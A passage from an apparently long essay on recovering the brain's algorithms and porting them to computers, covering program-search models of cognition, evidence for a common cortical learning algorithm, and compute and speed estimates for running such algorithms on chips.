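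A program that predicts well may still be a poor account of the mind. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, added steps to reject programs with an implausible structure and to remove redundant settings. Their programs predicted behaviour on three tasks about as well as specialised models. Without the structure check, the search tended to produce programs that broke known constraints on behaviour and whose settings were less consistently related to other measures of people's thinking.

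*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) deals with this problem by preferring simpler programs. It uses AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs over many generations, to model how people and language models play repeated games of rock, paper, scissors. The paper analyses the simplest programs that fit well, even where longer ones fit slightly better, and treats them as hypotheses about how the players choose.

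*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), the most ambitious study, examined wrong answers to puzzles from the original ARC test. In these puzzles, people see a few pairs of coloured grids, work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and apply it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, a language model made small changes to a program that solved the puzzle correctly, and the team kept any version that gave exactly the same wrong answer. This method reproduced 49% of more than 7,000 wrong attempts, with an average of about three changed lines.

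Many of the programs make sense as human mistakes. In one puzzle, the correct rule picks the least common object, while a program that reproduces a frequent mistake picks the object furthest to the right, which fits the first two examples but not the third. On the puzzles with solutions written by people, the programs for wrong answers were 19% shorter than the correct programs. Part of this difference came from the method, since it also shortened programs by 5% when it had to reproduce the right answer. The rest suggests that people often settle for a simpler rule.

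LeGris and colleagues caution that a program of this kind describes the rule a person applied, not how the person found it. An engineer would want to port the process of finding the rule. Even the rule is often uncertain, because for each wrong answer the method could explain, it typically found two different programs.

This work improves the prospects of finding the brain's algorithms, mainly by making candidates easier to produce. Researchers who once compared a handful of models can now search through thousands, written as code that any programmer can read. It is harder to tell apart programs that make the same choices by different steps, which requires either carefully chosen experiments or recordings from the brain. The dispute over dopamine would be a good place to try this. Researchers could search for short programs that predict both the licking and the dopamine signals in the experiments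 of Jeong and Qian, then identify the conditions under which the best programs' predictions differ. Both laboratories could then test those conditions on new mice.

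## Whether the cortex runs one algorithm or many

If every area of the cortex learns by the same procedure, researchers who work out that procedure in the visual cortex won't have to start again for each mental function. They will still have to find out what signals each of the other areas receives and what counts as an error there. If the areas learn in different ways, the long study of vision will help mainly with vision.

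Supporters of a single algorithm accept that cortical areas do different things, but claim that one learning procedure, given different inputs, can produce both the edge filters in V1 and the face axes in IT.

### Repeated columns and a small genome

In 1957 Vernon Mountcastle reported that an electrode moving straight down through the touch area of a cat's cortex met cell after cell that responded to the same kind of stimulation at about the same place on the body. Hubel and Wiesel later found a similar arrangement in V1 for the angles of lines. In 1978 Mountcastle proposed that the whole neocortex repeats one basic unit, the column, and that all columns process their inputs in much the same way. On this view, an area is visual because it receives signals from the eyes, not because its circuits are specially suited to seeing. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025)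 adds that columns in seemingly every region, including the sensory ones, send signals to parts of the brain that control movement.

The genome's small size, which Kurzweil used against Allen's complexity brake, is a more theoretical reason to expect repetition. Jacob Cannell argues in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) that genes can specify every connection in a brain of 1,000 neurons, but evolution has to build much larger brains by tiling simple modules. Human V1 has about 200 million neurons, but Cannell sees no reason to think it needs more instructions than a smaller area.

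This is only a weak argument against having several learning rules, because a rule takes up little space in the genome. By Kurzweil's estimate, about 25 million bytes of the genome specify the brain. If a learning rule took 10,000 bytes to specify, a tenth of those 25 million bytes would hold 250 rules, more than one for each of the 180 areas on a well-known map of the human cortex.

### Ferrets that see with the auditory cortex

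The most famous evidence for a common algorithm comes from Mriganka Sur's group at MIT, who connected ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. Ferrets are born so immature that fibres from the thalamus, the relay station below the cortex, have not yet grown into the cortex. One day after birth, without operating on the cortex itself, the team destroyed the superior colliculus, a brainstem centre where many fibres from the retina normally end, and cut off the thalamus's relay for sound from its usual input. Some of the retina's fibres then grew into that relay, which passed their signals on to the primary auditory cortex, or A1. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* traces the method to earlier work on hamsters and notes that similar surgery can send visual signals to the relay for touch.

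A1 normally maps sound frequency along one dimension. *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex* reports that A1 in the rewired ferrets contained a two-dimensional map of the visual scene. The cells in the rewired A1 had larger receptive fields than cells in V1, but the proportions of simple and complex cells were similar.

Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, then looked at how the cells were arranged. They showed striped patterns to adult ferrets and photographed the cortex, which reflects light slightly differently when it is active. In parts of V1, the preferred angles of neighbouring cells turn around a central point like the vanes of a pinwheel. The table compares four rewired ferrets with three normal ones.

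| | V1 in normal ferrets | A1 in rewired ferrets |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity for one angle | Sharp | Equally sharp |
| Pinwheel centres per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Patches of cells that share an angle | Smaller, regularly spaced | Larger, less regularly spaced |

The long-range connections within rewired A1 had also changed. They linked patches that responded to similar angles, as in V1, and their regularity was between that of V1 and normal auditory cortex. Since the surgery had changed only the source of the signals, the signals must have shaped this wiring.

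A companion experiment tested whether the animals could use these signals to see. The team rewired only one side of the brain, so that half of the visual scene reached the normal visual cortex and the other half reached A1. According to Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006), the ferrets learned to go left for a light on the normal side and right for a sound. When a light then appeared on the rewired side, they went left, treating it as a light rather than a sound. They could also distinguish wide stripes from narrow ones through the rewired pathway, though they saw less fine detail than through the normal one.

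Destroying the rewired A1 largely abolished the response to light on that side but not the response to sound, while damage to the usual visual relay made little difference. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept this as powerful evidence that the ferrets were using their auditory cortex to see, but doubt that this cortex had taken on a new function. To accept that, they would want to see a new input, a new computation and behaviour that depends on both. They point out that an animal can detect a light without using the cells' selectivity for angles. The ferrets' ability to tell stripes apart shows more than detection, but it doesn't prove that they could tell one angle from another.

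Makin and Krakauer prefer an explanation that Sur's group had also suggested, that "primary areas of sensory neocortex perform certain similar, stereotypical operations" whatever the input. On this view, A1 could handle signals from the eyes because it already had the right sort of circuit. This counts against the idea that a piece of cortex can change what it computes, but it is close to what Mountcastle proposed, at least for the sensory areas. The Pallas Lab, whose head helped carry out the behavioural experiment, also takes the result to mean that circuits in different cortical areas are very similar.

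The rewired cortex was still a poor copy of V1. Sur told MIT News, in *MIT researcher finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn to 'see'*, that it had "less graceful organization" and that the environment does not write on a blank slate. The cortex may also not have been purely auditory before the rewiring. Sharma and colleagues found no visual activity in A1 when they imaged it in two normal ferrets, but *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* reports that some neurons recorded in normal auditory cortex respond to light.

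The largest gap is that nobody seems to have repeated the experiment in an area with a very different function. Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation*, knew of no published success in routing visual signals to the prefrontal cortex, for example. They also suspect that chemical signals shared by the visual and auditory areas helped guide the fibres to A1. The ferret experiments are therefore good evidence that the sensory areas have a lot in common, but they provide almost no evidence about the areas that plan.

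### Touch and language in the visual cortex of blind people

Brain scans of people born blind have found activity in their visual cortex when they read braille, listen to complex sounds, or do language, number or memory tasks. Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, and Cannell cites a 2011 study in which such people relied mainly on visual cortex to process the clicks. If the same tissue can learn to process images in one person and sentences in another, its learning procedure must be very general.

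But activity in the visual cortex doesn't prove that blind people use it to perform a task. Other senses may send it weak signals in everyone, and these could become stronger when the eyes send nothing. To test whether the activity matters, researchers have disrupted the area with magnetic pulses. In one experiment, pulses over the back of the head doubled the number of mistakes blind people made when reading braille. Makin and Krakauer find this result suspicious because pulses over the touch area for the reading hand disrupted reading less. Researchers later found that pulses over V1 also disrupted blind people's processing of word meanings, so the braille mistakes may have come from trouble with language rather than touch. The effects of the pulses can also spread to other brain areas.

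Later studies found most of the activity in higher visual areas rather than V1. Some of those areas may respond to touch in sighted people too. An area that works out shapes could use input from the fingers as well as the eyes without learning a new kind of task. Language processing in V1 would be much stronger evidence for a universal learning procedure, but it is the least secure of the findings.

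Most babies who have a stroke around the time of birth are left with lifelong disabilities, whereas they should usually recover well if any part of the cortex could learn any function. Some develop normal language after losing the usual areas on the left, but they use the matching areas on the right, which already contribute to language in most people. This is evidence against cortical areas being completely interchangeable. It is weaker evidence against a shared learning rule, since a healthy area can't learn language if the necessary signals never reach it.

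### Cannell's and Byrnes's versions

Cannell contrasts the universal learning machine with evolved modularity, the idea from evolutionary psychology that the mind is a collection of inborn programs for tasks such as recognising faces and choosing mates. In Cannell's view, genes supply the machinery for learning and reward, a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits, and the brain learns everything else. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, learn to direct signals between parts of the cortex, somewhat like a computer's processor.

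One objection to the single-algorithm view is that the same functions appear in the same places in nearly everyone. Cannell replies that an area's function could depend on where its inputs come from, so that V1 becomes visual because the fibres from the visual relay end there. Macaques raised without seeing faces did not develop face patches, which also favours learning over a ready-made module for faces.

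Byrnes gives a more careful version in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, which he revised in January 2026. A part of the brain learns from scratch if its output is useless to the animal at first and becomes useful only through learning. Examples outside the brain are an empty memory stick and an artificial network whose connections start with random strengths. Byrnes thinks this describes more than 90% of the human brain by volume.

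| | Learns from scratch | Built in |
|---|---|---|
| Main parts | Cortex, striatum (part of the basal ganglia) and cerebellum | Brainstem and hypothalamus |
| At birth | Useless | Active and useful |
| What genes specify | Learning rules, layout and settings such as the speed of learning | Particular reactions |
| Example | Learning to recognise objects | A circuit that makes a mouse run from an approaching bird |

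The built-in parts can also change with experience, but only in narrow ways. One circuit in the hypothalamus makes a mouse more aggressive the more fights it has won. Byrnes compares this to a single adjustable number in a program, whereas the cortex may adjust a great many connections.

Byrnes says that the cortex could learn from scratch even if 50,000 parts of it had 50,000 different learning algorithms. But he strongly believes that the algorithms are similar, and that a researcher who really understood one area would be well on the way to understanding any other. He cites the anatomy of the cortex, which ranges fairly continuously from about three layers in its simplest form to about six in the neocortex. Small steps can easily change the settings of a single algorithm, but it is hard to imagine them turning one algorithm into an unrelated one while keeping every intermediate version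 useful.

Byrnes's evidence from newborns is less clear. If the cortex is useless at birth, the brainstem and hypothalamus must produce everything useful that a newborn does. Some researchers think that the cortex doesn't control a baby's movements at first. But Byrnes admits that it is hard to tell which part of the brain is responsible, and that even a newborn may have been learning in the womb. He relies most on the fact that assuming he is right has led him to satisfying explanations for many facts about the brain. This justifies continuing his work but gives others little reason to agree with him.

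### Many elementary operations

Marcus and colleagues wrote in 2014 that after about forty years of searching for a single cortical computation, researchers still didn't agree on what it was, which they found discouraging. They suggest that the cortex instead combines a variety of reusable operations. The following examples come from their provisional list.

| Operation | How neurons might do it | Where |
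|---|---|---|
| Classifying what the eyes see | Matching, pooling and normalisation | Visual system |
| Holding something in mind | Cells that keep one another firing | Prefrontal cortex |
| Putting events in order | Groups of cells that fire one after another | Language and motor areas |
| Binding a value to a variable | Activity in one place that points to the contents of another | Prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia |
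| Adjusting the strength of responses | Divisive normalisation | Many areas |

Binding is the operation least like anything in the early visual system. To understand "the dog chased the cat", a person has to assign "dog" to the role of chaser and be able to assign "cat" to the same role a moment later. Marcus and colleagues describe four different ways in which neurons might do this, but can't say which is right.

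They also list physical differences between areas. The fourth layer, where signals from the thalamus mainly arrive in V1, is hard to find in motor cortex. About 75% of the inhibitory cells in V1 contain the protein parvalbumin, while the largest group in prefrontal cortex, about 45%, contains a different protein, calretinin. Excitatory cells in prefrontal cortex can have up to 23 times as many spines, the small bumps where most of their inputs arrive, as those in V1. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex weaken briefly when used repeatedly, but some in the frontal cortex get stronger, which may help cells there keep firing after a stimulus has gone.

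These differences show that cortical areas don't all have identical circuits, but the areas could still share a learning procedure. Engineers use backpropagation to train both networks that classify pictures and networks with loops that remember sequences, and the two differ far more in layout than in how they learn. Byrnes therefore treats the differences between areas as settings of one algorithm. A fair objection is that this makes his view hard to refute, since he could call almost any difference a setting. To test the view, someone would have to specify the algorithm and list its settings.

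In 2016 Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording proposed an intermediate position, in which different parts of the brain learn by reducing different kinds of error, within layouts that suit their tasks. If they are right, someone who ported the learning rule from V1 would still need to find out which errors each of the other areas learns to reduce. That is less work than finding a new algorithm for every area, but for planning or language it could easily be harder than porting the learning rule.

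### What is known of the cortex's learning rule

We can't infer the learning rule from V1's edge filters, because many rules produce them. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a program to describe patches of natural photographs using as few active units as possible, and its units became edge filters. AlexNet developed similar filters by backpropagation while learning to label pictures. In 2011 Andrew Saxe and colleagues found that several different learning algorithms, when trained on suitable data, produced responses much like those of cells in the visual, auditory and touch areas. Cannell regards results like these as computational proof that one algorithm could serve the whole cortex. They do show that one algorithm is enough for the early sensory areas, but since different algorithms can produce similar filters, finding such filters in two areas doesn't prove that the areas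 share a rule.

Experiments on synapses give more direct evidence. The oldest idea, which Donald Hebb published in 1949, is that a connection gets stronger when one cell helps to make another fire. In 1997 Henry Markram and colleagues showed in slices of rat cortex that the order of the spikes matters. A common formula for the change in a connection's strength is:

change = A × exp(−Δt/τ) if the input fires first, and −B × exp(−Δt/τ) if it fires second

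Δt is the time between the two spikes, τ sets how quickly the effect fades as that time increases, and A and B set the size of the effect. If A is 1% and τ is 20 milliseconds, an input that fires 10 milliseconds before the receiving cell becomes about 0.6% stronger, while one that fires 40 milliseconds before the cell becomes about 0.1% stronger.

This rule uses only information available at the synapse, so a cell can easily follow it. By itself, though, it doesn't take into account whether the animal recognised the object or made the right decision. Backpropagation does, but its standard form must send errors backwards using the exact strengths of the forward connections, and synapses carry signals one way. Researchers have proposed many substitutes. In 2016, for instance, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that an artificial network can learn even when the errors return through fixed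 random connections. No experiment has established that the cortex uses any of these methods.

The learning rule may differ even within one cell. In 2025 William Wright, Takaki Komiyama and colleagues followed individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice that were learning a movement. On the branches near the surface of the brain, synapses tended to strengthen when their neighbours were active at the same time. On the branches around the cell body, the changes depended more on whether the cell itself fired. If the cortex does run one algorithm, it is therefore probably a set of rules that work together. Researchers know some of these rules but not how they combine to let an animal learn to see.

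### Hawkins's attempts to build on a common algorithm

Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer, has spent two decades trying to turn Mountcastle's idea into software. In 2005 he founded the company Numenta with Donna Dubinsky and Dileep George, who now works on brain-inspired AI at Astera. Their approach, Hierarchical Temporal Memory (HTM), treated the cortex as a memory that constantly predicts its next input.

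In later versions of HTM, the program has columns of model cells, and only about 2% of the columns are active at once. Cells that recognise the current situation prepare to fire. If the expected input arrives, only the prepared cells in each active column fire. If it doesn't, all the cells in the column fire, which marks a surprise. The program can measure how unusual an input is:

surprise = 1 − (active columns it predicted / all active columns)

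If 40 columns become active and the program had predicted 30 of them, the surprise is 0.25.

This works reasonably well for spotting faults in streams of data, such as readings from a machine. In 2017 Numenta's researchers compared HTM with other detectors on 58 data streams. HTM scored about 70 out of 100, just ahead of the runner-up and well ahead of most others. However, Numenta had designed the test, and other researchers later criticised the quality of the test data. In another comparison, HTM predicted New York taxi demand about as well as the standard neural networks of the time and adapted faster when the pattern changed. These are respectable results on narrow tasks, but HTM never came close to the best trained networks in vision or language.

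Hawkins's newer theory is that each column learns models of whole objects through movement. A column that receives signals from one fingertip can learn the shape of a cup by recording what the finger feels at each position. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes Monty, a program named after Mountcastle and made of copies of one learning module based on this idea. Each module stores features at locations in three-dimensional space. To recognise an object, a module lists possible objects and orientations, moves its sensor, and drops the possibilities that don't fit what it finds, such as a bowl when it finds a rim and then a handle. Modules with different sensors can also vote on what the object is, which makes recognition faster.

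Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty on a standard collection of household objects. It recognised the objects and their orientations, relied mainly on overall shape, and detected symmetries without special instruction. It could learn new objects without overwriting old ones, and they report that it learned quickly and used little computation compared with deep networks. These results are worth following up because most trained networks struggle to learn continuously from few examples.

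They are weak evidence about the cortex, however. Monty's designers wrote its three-dimensional coordinates into the program and did not aim for realistic neurons. According to the theory, columns use such coordinates for everything, including mathematics and ideas about society, but Monty has been tested on objects like cups. *The Thousand Brains Project* describes Monty as a simple, first-generation system. Transformers, which engineers train by backpropagation on text, pictures, sound and robot control, are still the best demonstration that one learning procedure can handle many kinds of task, but they do not show that the cortex is a general learner.

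### Experiments that compare areas

In *Towards Identifying the Systems-Level Primitives of Cortex by In-Circuit Testing* (2018), Leslie Valiant proposes stimulating a small group of cortical neurons directly and recording whether it can learn a basic task, such as responding to one pattern after repeated pairing with another. He expects to find a small set of operations at a level above single neurons. Researchers could run the same tests in V1, motor cortex and prefrontal cortex. If all three areas learned the same tasks under the same conditions, Mountcastle's idea would have its first direct support outside the senses. If prefrontal cortex could learn to bind values to variables and V1 could not, Marcus and colleagues would be right about at least one important operation.

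Tracking synapses in several cortical areas while animals learn, as Wright and Komiyama did in one area, would show whether the areas use different learning rules. A more dramatic test would be to route visual signals to the prefrontal cortex of a newborn animal. If the prefrontal cortex did not learn to process them, the result would be hard to interpret, because the fibres might not have formed working connections.

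The most useful result for porting would be a single learning program that reproduces several areas. Researchers would fix the learning rule, take the settings for each area from measurements of its cells and wiring, and supply its normal inputs. The program would then have to develop edge filters when given V1's settings, and cells that hold things in memory when given those of prefrontal cortex. Given A1's settings and signals from the eyes, it should produce sharp selectivity for angles and about a quarter of the usual number of pinwheels, as Sharma and colleagues found in the ferrets.

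## How much faster a ported algorithm would run

Neurons are very slow compared with computer chips. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces a passage from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* that puts a neuron's peak firing rate at about 200 spikes per second and a modern processor's clock at about 2 billion ticks per second:

2,000,000,000 / 200 = 10,000,000

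Bostrom argued that a computer would have its largest advantage on tasks that need long chains of steps, because the brain makes up for its slow parts by doing many things at once. One tick of a processor also does far less work than the brain does in the same time, so the ten-million-fold ratio doesn't give the speed-up for a whole task, although people sometimes assume it does.

### One operation per connection

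In 2008 researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory used a supercomputer called Roadrunner to test programs modelled on the visual cortex. They estimated the cortex's own work like this:

10 billion neurons × 10,000 connections each × 10 spikes per second = 10¹⁵ operations per second

An operation is a single addition or multiplication, and the estimate counts one each time a spike crosses a connection. A processor that ticks 2 billion times a second and does one operation per tick would need 500,000 seconds, or almost six days, to do one second of the visual cortex's work. By this count, the processor is 500,000 times slower than the visual cortex, rather than ten million times faster. Real processors do several operations per tick, but even one that did 16 would need about nine hours.

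Roadrunner reached 1.14 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so in theory it could run a connection-by-connection copy of the visual cortex as fast as the brain does, but not much faster. A single H100, an AI chip Nvidia introduced in 2022, does about as many operations per second.

The estimate of 10 billion neurons may be too high, since it is more than half of the roughly 16 billion in the whole cortex. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, uses 1 to 10 billion. With 1 billion neurons, an H100 could do enough arithmetic to run the copy ten times faster than the original, if its memory could hold the connections.

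### The same job in fewer operations

A port doesn't have to perform an operation for every connection. The MOS 6502, the processor whose transistors Jonas and Kording analysed, shows how much difference this can make. The original chip ran at about 1 million ticks per second. Carlsmith describes a program that simulated every transistor and managed about 1,000 ticks per second, even on a vastly faster computer. Other programs skip the transistors and reproduce what each of the chip's instructions does. In 2013 Marc Bellemare and colleagues reported that such a program could run Atari games at up to 6,000 frames per second, compared with 60 on the original console. Simulating the transistors was therefore a thousand times slower than the real chip, while reproducing the instructions was up to a hundred times faster, mainly because the second method uses what people know about how the chip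 works.

Nobody has an equivalent set of instructions for the visual cortex. The closest substitute is a convolutional network, which does one of the cortex's jobs without following all of its steps. The table uses Carlsmith's figures for three networks and for the V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017 that can do about 10¹⁴ operations per second. People can recognise about ten images per second.

| Network | Job | Operations per image | Most images per second on a V100 | Compared with a person |
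|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B2 | Label the picture | 10⁹ | 100,000 | 10,000 times |
| ResNet-152 | Label the picture | 10¹⁰ | 10,000 | 1,000 times |
| EfficientDet-D7 | Find and label each object | 3 × 10¹¹ | 330 | 33 times |

These are ceilings, because they assume that the chip never has to wait for data. Real chips fall well short of them. ResNet-50, a smaller relative of ResNet-152, needs about 8 billion operations per image. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at low precision, which gives a ceiling of 250,000 images per second. In MLPerf, the industry's standard set of speed tests, an H100 has processed more than 80,000 images per second.

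That figure is throughput, the number of results per second, and the chip reaches it by processing many pictures at once. Latency, the time one result takes, is about half a millisecond when the chip processes a single picture alone. At full throughput the chip would finish about 40 pictures in that time, so a single picture leaves most of the chip idle.

A monkey's inferotemporal cortex needs about 100 milliseconds to signal what kind of object is in a picture. The network is therefore about 200 times faster at recognising one picture, and about 8,000 times faster than a person at working through a large set of them. Only the 200-fold speedup amounts to faster thought, because the 8,000-fold speedup is more like having thousands of people work in parallel, which doesn't help when each step depends on the one before.

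Vision programs were sometimes slow even on a computer. One of the Los Alamos programs took about 38 seconds on an ordinary workstation to process a black-and-white image of 320 by 240 pixels. The team estimated that the program would take about a day to process a colour image of a million pixels if it had as many feature detectors as a person has.

### What the fast networks leave out

The comparison is biased in the networks' favor, because the visual cortex does much more than label pictures. According to Carlsmith, V1 can fill in the missing parts of an interrupted moving pattern, and its activity in mice reflects how the animal is moving and where it thinks it is. The visual cortex also keeps learning, while a typical image network's weights stay fixed after training.

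The networks in the table have an easier task than people do, even at labelling. They choose among 1,000 categories, whereas people can probably tell apart more than 10,000. They typically take in about 150,000 numbers per picture, while about a million nerve fibres leave each human eye. Networks' accuracy fell by 40 to 45 percentage points on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs designed to remove helpful coincidences such as familiar backgrounds. Later networks recovered part of the loss.

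Carlsmith guesses that labelling pictures as well as people do might take 10 to 1,000 times as many operations as EfficientNet-B2 uses, but says the top figure came "out of thin air". At 1,000 times, each picture would need 10¹² operations. A V100 could then label at most 100 pictures per second, only ten times as many as a person can, and an H100 at most about 1,000.

### Simulations that run slower than life

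Simulating individual cells takes far more computation. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network of 100 billion simple model neurons, about as many as a human brain has. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days on 27 processors, more than 4 million times slower than real time.

Hardware has improved greatly since then, but researchers have used much of the gain to simulate neurons in more detail. In 2025 a team including Tadashi Yamazaki and Anton Arkhipov simulated a whole mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. They divided each neuron into many compartments, each with its own voltage, to capture how signals spread along its branches. Simulating one second of activity took about 32 seconds.

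Simulations can run faster than the brain when they use simpler cells and a smaller piece of cortex. In 2023 Kevin Kauth and colleagues ran a standard model of the tissue under one square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, at 20 times its biological speed, using a cluster of reprogrammable chips that they had designed for the purpose. The model's neurons only add up inputs and fire at a threshold, and the model does no useful task, so the result shows how fast a circuit of this size can run but not how fast it could perform a mental task.

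### Carlsmith's range for the whole brain

Carlsmith tried to estimate how much computing would be enough to do any mental task that a human brain can, given the right software. The main estimate counts spikes crossing synapses:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 operations per spike = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second

The low end allows one operation each time a spike crosses a synapse, and the high end allows more, to cover more complicated synapses and learning. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the brain's abilities require more than 10²¹.

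The retina and the visual cortex serve as checks on this range. For the retina, Carlsmith starts from Moravec's comparison with programs that detect edges and motion:

1 million output cells × 100 calculations × 10 times per second = 10⁹ calculations per second

The brain is between 1,000 and 1 million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, weight, energy use or synapses. Multiplying the retina's figure by these factors gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. Moravec chose a factor of 100,000, which gives the 100 trillion in the comment for Edge. That was then the power of about a million personal computers.

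But the retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating where a moving object is going. Newer networks that predict the spikes of the retina's output cells would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per second for the entire retina, and scaling that up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith treats this as only weak evidence for a higher requirement, because the networks may be much larger than necessary.

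For the visual cortex, the calculation starts with the 10¹⁰ operations a second that EfficientNet-B2 takes to label ten pictures a second. We then have to guess how many times more computing a network as good as a person would use, and what share of the brain's capacity goes into this kind of task.

whole brain = 10¹⁰ × extra computing / share of the brain

| Guess | Extra computing | Share of the brain | Whole brain, operations per second |
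|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 times | 0.1–1% | 10¹³–10¹⁴ |
| Middle | 100 times | 0.01–0.1% | 10¹⁵–10¹⁶ |
| High | 1,000 times | 0.003–0.03% | 3 × 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ |

The results fall close to the main range, but the guesses are so rough that this is only slightly reassuring. Carlsmith compares the second guess to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces.

Counting synapses may also overstate the computation a port needs, just as counting transistors would overstate what a chip can do. A V100 has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion cycles per second. Counting one operation per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, 200,000 times what the chip can do.

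The possible speed-up is very uncertain across Carlsmith's range. If 10¹³ operations per second are enough, one H100 has the arithmetic capacity to do a brain's work 100 times faster than the brain does. If the work takes 10¹⁵, the H100 can just match the brain's speed, and at 10¹⁷ it would be 100 times slower. Detailed simulation can take even more computation. Fugaku can do about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, more than the top of the range for a human brain, yet it simulated a mouse cortex slower than real time.

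### Memory, order and distance

Besides doing the arithmetic, a chip has to fetch the connection strengths from memory. In the Los Alamos estimate, the visual cortex has 10¹⁴ connections. At one byte each, their strengths would fill 100 terabytes. A standard H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing them would take 1,250 cards, although one card could do the arithmetic. Storing all the synaptic strengths in Izhikevich's simulation would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so the program had to recompute the wiring at every time step. Zanichelli and colleagues say that memory and the links between chips, not processing power, are now the main hardware limits on simulating mammal brains.

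Some steps also have to wait for others. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a 2024 essay, lists the delays on Nvidia's A100 chip. Reading from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks of the chip's clock, and reading from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. Multiplying two tables of numbers, the basic step in a neural network, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. Multiplying tables large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds.

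A large language model of the time might have had 100 layers with two such steps in each, all in sequence:

200 steps × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

Each pass produces one token, a word or part of a word, so the model could write about 50 tokens per second. By the essay's estimate, that is roughly 20 times faster than a person types, far less than ten million times. But the limit depends on the type of chip. Later in 2024, the chip company Cerebras reported 969 tokens per second from a model with 405 billion weights, using very large chips that keep the weights close to the circuits that multiply them.

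More specialised hardware could run the algorithm even faster. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person, even if it took 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one spike. That could be right if every neuron had its own circuit, but on today's AI chips, all the units of a network share a much smaller number of circuits.

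A commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* calculated that giving each of 175 billion connections its own multiplier would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100, but that the network might then run about a million times faster than a brain. The essay's author replied that a chip with 10¹⁵ multipliers would be more than a kilometre across. Light takes about 3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so such a chip could complete at most about 300,000 steps per second if each step involved the whole chip. The commenter proposed splitting the network among thousands of smaller chips, but thought nobody would build such a machine soon, because slower chips that share circuits among connections earn more for the same silicon.

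BrainScaleS-2, a chip from Heidelberg University, has a separate electrical circuit for each of its 512 artificial neurons and runs them about 1,000 times faster than real neurons. So far, though, nobody has built a system that runs at that speed with anywhere near as many neurons as a brain.

### Waiting for the world

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a job you can't speed up soon dominates the time it takes. If p is the share of the original time that goes into the part you can speed up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes, the speed-up S of the whole job is:

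S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a chemist spends 90% of a project thinking and 10% waiting for reactions to finish. A program that did the thinking 1,000 times faster would finish the project 1 / (0.1 + 0.0009) = 9.9 times as fast. Doing the thinking ten million times faster would raise this only to 10.

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 10 million times faster |
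|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Movement usually limits how fast a robot can work. If it takes a tenth of a second to recognise a cup and nine tenths to pick it up, instant recognition would save only a tenth of the time. A proof in pure mathematics, by contrast, may require no waiting.

Learning can run into the same limit, because a program that has to learn by handling real objects can't collect experience any faster than the objects move. Learning from stored pictures can be much faster than a baby's learning. Training ResNet-152 took about 10¹⁹ operations, which a V100 GPU at full capacity could do in 28 hours, while a baby needs months to see well. Sandberg (2018), a paper on the limits and effects of faster computing, adds that fast decisions may be no better than slow ones, because they may rest on little data.

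### Cannell's fast minds on slow computers

In 2011, Jacob Cannell imagined engineers who understood the cortex well enough to rebuild its circuits in silicon. A step that takes a neuron about a millisecond would take a transistor about a nanosecond, so the resulting mind could run a million times faster than ours. At that speed, it would experience a subjective year every 32 seconds.

But the ordinary computers this mind used would be no faster. To the mind, a processor with a billion ticks per second would seem to tick only a thousand times per second, slower than the computers of the 1950s. The mind would wait more than 11 subjective days for a program that takes one second to run. Its speed would therefore help most with work it could do in its head, such as mathematics, and much less with work that involved running large programs, such as training other AI systems.

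Cannell expected the first such machines to be much slower than this, running between one and a few dozen times the speed of a living brain. The main obstacle was memory, because the chips would have to fetch a huge number of synaptic strengths. Once engineers overcame that, signals between distant parts of the cortex would eventually limit the speed. If the cortex has 20 billion neurons that fire once a second on average, and about 5% of the connections are long, the long-range traffic is roughly a billion bytes per second, which a computer network can easily carry. At 1,000 times the brain's speed, the traffic becomes a trillion bytes per second, and Cannell thought the best links of 2011 would limit the speed-up to between 100 and 1,000 times.

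### What speed-up the evidence supports

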